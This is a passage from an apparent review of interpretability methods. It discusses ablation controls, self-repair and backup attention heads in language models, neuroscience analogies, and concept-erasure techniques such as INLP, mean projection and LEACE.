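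Shuffling can itself be too harsh, because it may put large values where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried a control that kept every number in place but flipped some signs. It gave nearly the same average for MambaVision.

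Despite these results, MambaVision may still rely on what its blocks compute. The control keeps a block's output and adds noise to it, so equal damage means only that removing the output lowers accuracy about as much as adding that amount of noise. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.58 points, almost seven times the total from ablating them one at a time. A control that used the same shuffle for blocks in the same stage, so that their changes still reinforced each other, lowered it by 7.81 points. The model relied on the attention blocks as a group, which was largely undetectable when they were ablated singly.

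### Sudden silencing in animals

Neuroscientists have made the same inference from damage to function for much longer, and have found cases where it fails. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could barely do the task. But rats with permanent and much larger lesions in the same area performed normally when tested five to ten days later, with no practice in between. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy after an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex.

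Experiments on zebra finches suggested an explanation. Silencing a brain area called Nif reduced the birds' songs to something like the babbling of young birds, but birds sang normally two days after Nif was destroyed. Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. After the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, activity in HVC on that side fell sharply and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the following days, along with the song. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but the area supplies no essential information, and instructive if it does.

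Every ablation of a trained network resembles sudden silencing in that the network's parameters stay fixed, so its later layers never adjust as HVC did. Mean and optimal ablation reduce this problem by giving later layers a suitable constant input. Retraining the network after the ablation would let it adjust, but would also let it learn a new way to do the task, which the rats and finches had no opportunity to do.

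A sudden deficit can also be a true sign of reliance even when the animal later recovers. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained mice to detect faint visual patterns. Silencing the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials severely impaired them. The mice largely recovered when the researchers silenced it throughout every session for six days, but the deficit came back when it was again silenced only on some trials. The mice neither stayed resistant to the silencing nor started each session of continuous silencing badly, and one of these should have happened if other areas had merely needed time to adjust to the missing input. Quintana and colleagues concluded that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and switch to other areas when it is unavailable.

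### The Donkey Kong transistor

In animals, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers fully understand its design. Jonas and Kording removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

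Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to draw the usual conclusion that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary numbers, and none is specialised for a game. Their ablations had none of the technical faults described above, since each removed exactly one transistor from a deterministic system. The mistake was to infer a component's function from the few behaviours tested.

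### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often guard against mistaking general disruption for a specific impairment by looking for a double dissociation, where one lesion impairs one function but not another, and a different lesion does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example of Broca's area, where damage impairs producing speech, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs understanding it. The traditional conclusion is that the two areas are relatively independent.

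*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a more modest conclusion. Suppose that scores on two tasks both depend on a single quantity, such as how much of the network still works, and that neither score falls when this quantity rises. In an invented example, two ablations leave these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation A | 40% | 90% |
| After ablation B | 80% | 60% |

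Task 1 scores are higher after ablation B, but task 2 scores are higher after ablation A. If the ablations differed only in how much damage they did, the less damaging one would leave higher scores on both tasks, so they must differ in some other way too. A single dissociation wouldn't show this, because if B had left both scores at 95%, A might simply do more damage and task 1 might be more fragile.

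The proof requires both scores to fall as damage increases, which isn't guaranteed. In MambaVision, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class.

Critics object to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial neural network that read words. Damage to one pathway impaired mainly abstract words, and damage to another impaired mainly concrete ones. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so the pattern didn't require a module for each kind of word. Chater likewise argues that double dissociation can't be a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can count against a theory if no model based on that theory can reproduce it.

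Experiments on language models suggest similar caution. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention and damage to feed-forward blocks produced different patterns of language errors, but warned against equating these parts with areas of the brain. In Li and Subramani's experiments, performance on a task usually fell most when its own neuron circuit was removed, much as in a double dissociation. But most of the neurons that mattered for one example didn't recur across the task, so the circuits were not stable modules.

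### What a well-controlled drop establishes

Suppose researchers have checked that their code removes the right component, chosen a replacement that adds little false information, and measured a continuous score on new examples. If the score drops more than in matched controls, that is strong evidence that the model relies on the component's output for that behaviour on that kind of input. The drop doesn't show what information the output carries, or whether the component computed that information or only passed it on.

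Removing the five chosen heads caused a larger drop than removing any of Huang's control sets, which is strong evidence that those heads matter more than others. But removing heads that do general work would also cause a large drop. The only way to tell whether the five heads have a special role in copying is to also test their removal on other tasks that the model can do.

Narrower ablations can make the claim more precise. Yao and colleagues traced head 7's effect on agreement in pythia-1b to a single direction in the head's output. To find out whether that direction affects only agreement, researchers could ablate it and test whether the model still chooses correctly between "it" and "them".

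## If removing a component changes nothing, was it unused?

An ablation that leaves performance unchanged is usually weaker evidence than one that lowers it, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the removed component.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does the name-completion task described earlier. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

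Wang and colleagues traced the answer to three attention heads, which they called name movers. At the last position, these heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Yet ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The researchers then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the output and found new ones. They selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied "John".

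Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated whole attention layers one at a time. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where changes downstream restored about 70% of the lost logit.

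### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two effects of changing a component:

- The direct effect is the change in the output if every other component keeps its original value.
- The total effect is the change in the output if later components respond to the edit as they normally would.

Ablating a component measures its total effect on the output. Its direct effect is easy to calculate because the final residual stream is a sum of contributions, and each contribution adds a separate amount to each logit when the final rescaling is held fixed.

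One might expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation also deprives later components of an input. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the discrepancy as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and its replacement output adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −0.5, so if the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the drop would miss 60% of the head's direct contribution.

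Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in several families of models, using general text instead of a single task. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the amount varied greatly. The model might barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate on another, where removing the head raised the logit of the correct next token.

### Where the repair comes from

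Some of the repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final activation by a scale factor, S, that is proportional to the activation's size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the new factor, S′, is smaller too and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

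change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would change by −0.5, so rescaling accounts for 0.29 of the 0.3 of self-repair in the previous example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

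They also found neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. For one head they examined closely, the neurons responsible varied so much between prompts that no single neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

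Erasure and backup can produce the same small drop. The drop of 0.3x correctly measures the head's net contribution to the intact model if a neuron was already cancelling most of the head's output, but understates that contribution if a backup took over only after the ablation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which resembles erasure. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed by one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the model's answer.

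Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the counterpart. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value v, the dose λ is

m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements. A dose of −1 sets it to the counterpart's activation.

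Suppose the activation is 4 on the input and 2 on its counterpart, so that m = 3 and Δ = −2:

| Neuron set to | Dose | What the edit does to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 3 | 0 | Removes it |
| 2 | −1 | Reverses it |
| 0 | −3 | Reverses it and makes it three times as strong |

Setting this neuron to zero does much more than remove its signal. On the counterpart, the same edit is a dose of +3, which triples the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose for a particular pair can be large if its two activations are close, and in the experiments it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

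Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict at different doses. For a direction r, they propose the affine law

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is r's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is positive, r passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. If γ_r is negative, r contributes more as the signal weakens and is called a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own_r averages about −0.22 over true and false statements and γ_r is −0.73. The line therefore gives a contribution of −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 with the signal removed and +0.51 with it reversed. After the reversal, the neuron would look like a backup that had switched on to preserve the answer, although its contribution had followed the same line throughout.

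Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. A backup that stayed inactive until the core's signal fell below some threshold should have given a flat line followed by a rise. They conclude that compensation is an opposition already present in the intact model, and that ablation only releases it.

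### One explanation or several?

The evidence for the affine law covers a narrow range. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't predict the size of the repair after a dose of −3 like the one in the example. Within the range, a slight curve fitted the intermediate doses better than a straight line. The main experiments cover one task and read the answer at one token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their association with words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

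Their test on GPT-2 small used Wang and colleagues' task and heads. Their edit to two name movers could affect ten of those heads. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The head with by far the steepest slope was already known to suppress the name the model was about to predict.

Other measurements on this task also suggest that "backup" is a misleading name for some of these heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the eight backups together already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 with the name movers removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating one backup head helped the model when the name movers were present but hurt it when they were absent. Three other backups had about the same effect whether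 or not the name movers were present.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, other components contributed 0.51, and the final rescaling contributed most of the remaining 0.14. The reduced suppression fits Ahmad and colleagues' account well. The other components' contribution might fit too, but a single ablation can't show whether they were following a fixed slope or switching on. Rescaling is a separate mechanism that explained at most 4.5% of the repair Ahmad and colleagues checked, but Rushing and Nanda found that it played a much larger role on general text.

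Standing opposition therefore seems to be a common cause of self-repair, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the only one. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that are inactive until an ablation activates them.

### Ablating several components together

If a backup compensates for a removed component, removing both should reveal the component's effect. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers alone lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

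Testing every combination is again impractical, since the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' full circuit form about 67 million subsets. To check whether they had missed any heads, they removed the same subset from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. They found no large gaps between the two when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which built up a subset step by step, found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes another approach, which uses the model's weights to choose groups of heads and then ablates each group together.

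Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from a prompt containing different names, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were replaced. A large ablation can therefore also produce a null result because its effects cancel.

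Joint ablation also can't show which components in a set the intact model was using, because a backup that was idle until the ablation can give the same results as a copy that was always active.

### Measuring around the repair

The direct effect takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on how later components respond, so it can reveal a name mover even if that head has perfect backups. But it measures only what a component adds directly to the output. A head that influences where the name movers attend may have almost no direct effect. A component at an earlier token has none, because its signal can reach the last position only through a later head. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects. A large direct effect can also be misleading if later neurons cancel most of it.

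Patching in both directions is another check that takes fairly little compute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing one name mover head's output in a run on the original prompt (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while putting its original output into a run with different names (denoising) raised the difference by 2.58. But denoising gave values near zero for heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads help only when other heads are working too.

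Researchers can also ablate a component while holding the later heads that respond to it at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues did this in several Pythia models after removing heads that retrieve the right name:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
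| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means performance improved. In the two smaller models, an ordinary ablation would have made these heads look useless or slightly harmful. With the other heads held fixed, performance fell by about as much as the removed heads had contributed. The largest model compensated for much less of the damage, so a null result may be more informative in some models than in others.

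This method requires the researcher to identify the heads that respond. Holding every later component fixed removes that requirement, but the experiment then measures only the component's direct effect, not its effects through later components. Holding only some of them fixed can also push the model off-distribution.

### Varying the dose

Varying the strength of an ablation shows whether it removed a signal, left some of it or reversed it. This requires pairs of inputs with opposite answers and a separate run for each strength. To find later components that offset the ablation's effect, researchers must also measure those components at every strength, which takes many more runs.

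Varying the strength of an intervention doesn't by itself prevent other parts of the model from compensating. If they exactly offset the component's effect, the output stays the same at every strength, and the researcher has to hold them fixed to see that effect, as with the cancelling paths described earlier.

### Searching again after the first removal

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become more important after a chosen set has been removed. It ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the chosen set removed, and subtracts the first effect from the second. Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be essential, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

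With the three name movers as the chosen set, the method ranked a backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers chose other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method wasn't just detecting general disruption. They then removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs. This lowered the model's score by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads, which shows that the selected heads accounted for much of the repair.

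The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the researcher has to supply the first set. That is easy for a known circuit and harder when ablating each component alone has changed nothing. The method can also miss two backups that compensate for each other, since removing either one would still change nothing. On other mechanisms, its rankings agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

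### Not needed or not used?

If ablating a component changes nothing, this suggests that the model doesn't need it, because the rest of the network can produce the same behaviour without it on the inputs tested. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads. But a model can use components it doesn't need. The name movers, for example, copy the right name to the output in the intact model, even though the model does nearly as well without them.

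Conversely, a backup component that the intact model wasn't using may become necessary after another component is ablated. Its importance in the damaged model is then evidence about how the model compensates for damage, not about how it normally works.

A null result is evidence that the model didn't use a component if the ablation removed the relevant signal, the behavioural measure could have detected a loss, and compensation is unlikely to have hidden one. Recording how later components respond makes it easier to check for compensation. If their outputs barely change and the ablated component's direct effect is close to zero, there is little sign of compensation. If their outputs change a lot but the changes cancel out, the null result is very weak evidence about whether the model used the component.

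Even if nothing else in the network responds when a component is ablated, the component could still be one of two copies that feed an OR, like those in the toy network described earlier. Ablating one copy leaves the OR's output unchanged, so nothing after it responds. The researcher therefore also needs to ablate the component together with plausible substitutes, and to show that the same procedure can detect a component with a known backup.

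In the earlier hypothetical example, ablation missed 40% of the cases in which the model relied on a component, and a null result lowered the probability of reliance from 50% to 30%. Suppose these further tests would detect three quarters of the missed cases and never give a false positive. If they also found nothing, the probability would fall to about 10%.

Later components often make up for only part of the loss when a component is removed, so the size of the drop can also help estimate how much that component contributed. If later components reliably restored 70% of a loss, a drop of at most 0.02 logits would imply an original contribution of at most about 0.07. But this reasoning fails when they restore all of the loss or more. In pythia-1b, the heads that Gupta and colleagues removed had contributed 0.80 logits, and the model did better without them.

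## What does erasing a property from the activations show?

Ablating a head removes everything that head carries, but other parts of the network may hold the same information. Erasure instead targets a specific property, editing the activations until probes can no longer decode it. If performance then drops, that suggests the model relied on the property. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the property the edit removed and what else it removed.

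### Deleting one direction

The simplest edit deletes the direction that a probe has found. If h is an activation and w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

This guarantees that h′ has no component along w, so the original probe now gives the same output for every input. Other probes may still recover the property. In the two-copy toy network, for example, deleting one copy of the bit leaves the other, which a new probe can read perfectly.

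*Refit the Probe* reports how often a newly trained probe can still recover a property after one direction is deleted from the activations. The experiments used small four-layer models of five designs, each trained on one of three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits had contained an odd number of ones so far (its parity), combining a series of permutations, or tracking how deeply brackets were nested. Four training runs for each combination of design and task gave 60 models. In 58 of them, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

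Neither ablation result was informative about the property, because the information was still in the activations after the direction was deleted. The deletion lowered performance by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, but on brackets it reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third. The drop on brackets showed that the model was sensitive to one way of encoding depth.

Deleting a direction can also remove almost nothing from the activations. Researchers often rescale every entry of the activations to the same variance before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can give large weights to entries that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction for parity accounted for no more of the activation than a random direction did. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but the deletion removed too little to test whether the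 model relied on parity.

### Repeating the deletion

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's directions from the activations, and repeats until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common class. If W is a probe's weight matrix and P is the projection that deletes its directions, then WPh = 0 for every activation h.

INLP therefore guarantees that every probe it trained and then deleted gives the same output for every input. The last probe's failure also suggests, but doesn't prove, that other linear probes would fail. But INLP doesn't limit how much other information the deletions remove.

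Kumar and colleagues proved that this other damage can begin with the first deletion. In the invented example used earlier, the first entry of each activation encodes an author's gender and the second a tweet's sentiment, but the probe for gender adds the two. Deleting its direction produces the third column of this table:

| Author and sentiment | Original activation | Probe's direction deleted | Mean projection | LEACE |
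|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman, negative | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Man, negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Man, positive | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

A classifier that uses only the sign of the second entry has perfect accuracy on the original activations and never uses gender. After the deletion, the second entry is 0 for half of the tweets, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 75% if it guesses on those. A researcher would take this drop as evidence that the classifier relied on gender. A probe can still predict gender from the other two activations, so INLP would continue. Its next step would delete the direction (1, −1) and reduce all four activations to (0, 0).

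In experiments on real text, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the property. Afterwards, the classifiers either used it or were less accurate.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Two newer methods calculate what to delete from class averages and don't train a probe. For each class of the property, mean projection takes

wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ

where uᵢ is the average activation in class i and uᵣ is the average over all other classes. It then deletes all of these directions at once. In the example, the average activation is (2, 0) for women and (−2, 0) for men, so mean projection deletes exactly the first entry and leaves sentiment intact.

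LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that has the same effect on the averages. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that then covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, both methods subtract a multiple of d, the difference between the two class averages:

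mean projection: x′ = x − [(d · x) / (d · d)] d

LEACE: x′ = x − [(d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the table, LEACE moves each activation by a squared distance of 4, compared with an average of 5 for mean projection.

*LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, proves that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average output for a class is its output on the class's average activation. Every class therefore gets the same average output. For a convex loss, such as the log loss that most probes minimise, replacing varying outputs with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. LEACE and mean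 projection both make the averages equal, so both have this guarantee on the data used to calculate them.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss, so a linear rule can sometimes beat chance after the erasure. If the values along some direction are −1, −1 and 2 for singular subjects and 1, 1 and −2 for plural ones, both averages are zero, but guessing "plural" for positive values and "singular" for negative ones is right four times out of six. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. In the earlier example of an activation with two random bits, where the property is whether they differ, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave the activation unchanged. A probe with a hidden layer could still predict the property perfectly.

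No method can fully erase a property and also keep other information that predicts it. In the earlier example where a tweet's sentiment usually revealed its author's gender, fully erasing gender would also have to remove information about sentiment. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows this with simulated data. The more strongly one variable depended on the erased property, the more of that variable the method removed, while two independent variables remained almost perfectly recoverable. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore tests erasure with separate probes for each class of the main task, so that the probes can't predict the erased property from the task's label.

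### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased each property from the 768-entry activations of the last layer. In their first experiments, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time.

Deleting hundreds of directions might harm a model whatever those directions contain, so for comparison they deleted the same number of random ones. To test whether INLP had removed more than the property, they added the correct label for each word back to the erased activations, retrained the output step and checked whether accuracy recovered.

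| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After INLP, with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
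| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech, named entities and dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being its subject. Their evidence is strongest for the 12 parts of speech, where INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points and random deletion lowered it by fewer than 5. BERT's errors also fit their conclusion. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing part of speech reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

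To erase dependency labels, INLP deleted all but 30 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions did almost as much damage. Restoring the labels didn't restore performance, so INLP must have removed other information that BERT needed.

Recovery after restoring the labels is limited evidence that the edit removed only the target property. Adding labels to the unedited activations and retraining raised accuracy to 3 or 4 points above BERT's normal score, so the labels and retraining help even when nothing has been removed. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the edit may have removed unrelated information that the labels make up for.

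### The null result for phrase boundaries

Before the erasure, a probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word started a phrase, while always guessing the more common answer would have been 59% accurate. After the erasure, the probe did no better than that baseline, yet BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in its last one.

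In other experiments, BERT had to predict hidden words and so depended more on the context. Erasing information about phrase starts from the last layer lowered its accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.46%. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%, compared with 57.27% for random deletion. These effects are small, but erasure in some middle layers had larger ones. The null result was therefore specific to one layer and to a task in which BERT could see the answer.

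Later layers can also recover what an edit has erased. After INLP removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers of BERT, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP removes only what linear probes can detect, so the later layers may have rebuilt the property from information that was encoded nonlinearly. Erasing a property at one layer can therefore have little effect on behaviour even if the model depends on that property throughout.

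### Repeating the experiment with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. This table gives BERT's accuracy after each edit, compared with 94.12% normally:

| Method | Dependencies: targeted / random | 45 parts of speech: targeted / random | 12 parts of speech: targeted / random |
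|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for dependencies and for the 45 parts of speech. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, this meant there was no evidence that BERT relied on either property. But the random control was very likely to produce this result whether or not BERT relied on them. For dependencies, it deleted 779 random directions, which almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, leaving nothing. The 4.67% is probably BERT's score with an empty activation.

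Mean projection and LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions to erase dependency information. Deleting 41 random directions barely lowered accuracy, while deleting the targeted ones lowered it by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with both methods, compared with 87% after INLP. The dependency result, which was uninterpretable with INLP, was therefore positive with these smaller edits. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on phrase boundaries, so that null result still depends on INLP.

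The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. For the 12 parts of speech, targeted deletion lowered accuracy by 28 points more than random deletion in the original study. In the repeat, the difference was 17 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. All four results show that BERT relies on something in the deleted directions, but most of the original drop probably came from losing other information.

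The choice of erasure method can also change where the property seems to matter. *LEACE* compares two methods by erasing part of speech from each layer of BERT in turn. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, yet probes could still beat the majority guess. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. A researcher using only INLP would have placed BERT's reliance on part of speech much earlier.

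Because LEACE makes such small edits, researchers can apply it at every layer, so later layers have less chance to restore the property. The *LEACE* experiments erased part of speech this way in seven language models. In LLaMA-7B, the average prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions. These are strong positive results, but 3.20 is worse than the 2.66 a model could achieve using only overall token frequencies. Losing part of speech shouldn't make predictions worse than ignoring context entirely, so the edits probably also gave Pythia's later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

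### From near-zero drops to large ones

*Refit the Probe* also applied INLP to its small models, with a limit of 100 directions out of 128. On parity and permutations, where deleting one direction had cost almost nothing, the larger deletions removed between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Random deletions of the same size removed at most 3.9%. Some representative results, averaged over four training runs, are:

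| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Above-chance accuracy lost | Lost after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93% | 59% |

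The comparison between one direction and many is striking, but several of the erasures were incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, INLP reached its limit in at least one run before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost nearly all of its accuracy on parity, yet a new probe could still predict parity correctly 86% of the time. The paper's objection to deleting one direction therefore applies here too. The drop in accuracy shows that the LSTM depended on the deleted directions, but it doesn't show what the LSTM would do without any information about parity. For bracket depth, deleting 100 random directions was very damaging, but with only 32 directions deleted, the transformer's loss was 83%, compared with 4% for random ones.

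Erasure was even less complete in larger, pretrained models. INLP deleted 256 of 768 directions but reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On parity, Pythia-160M lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were deleted. *Refit the Probe* treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure.

The study has only one clean null result. In one Mamba model trained on parity, INLP deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, and the model's performance didn't change. This doesn't rule out that the model relied on parity, because parity was the answer it had to give, so it must have represented parity somehow.

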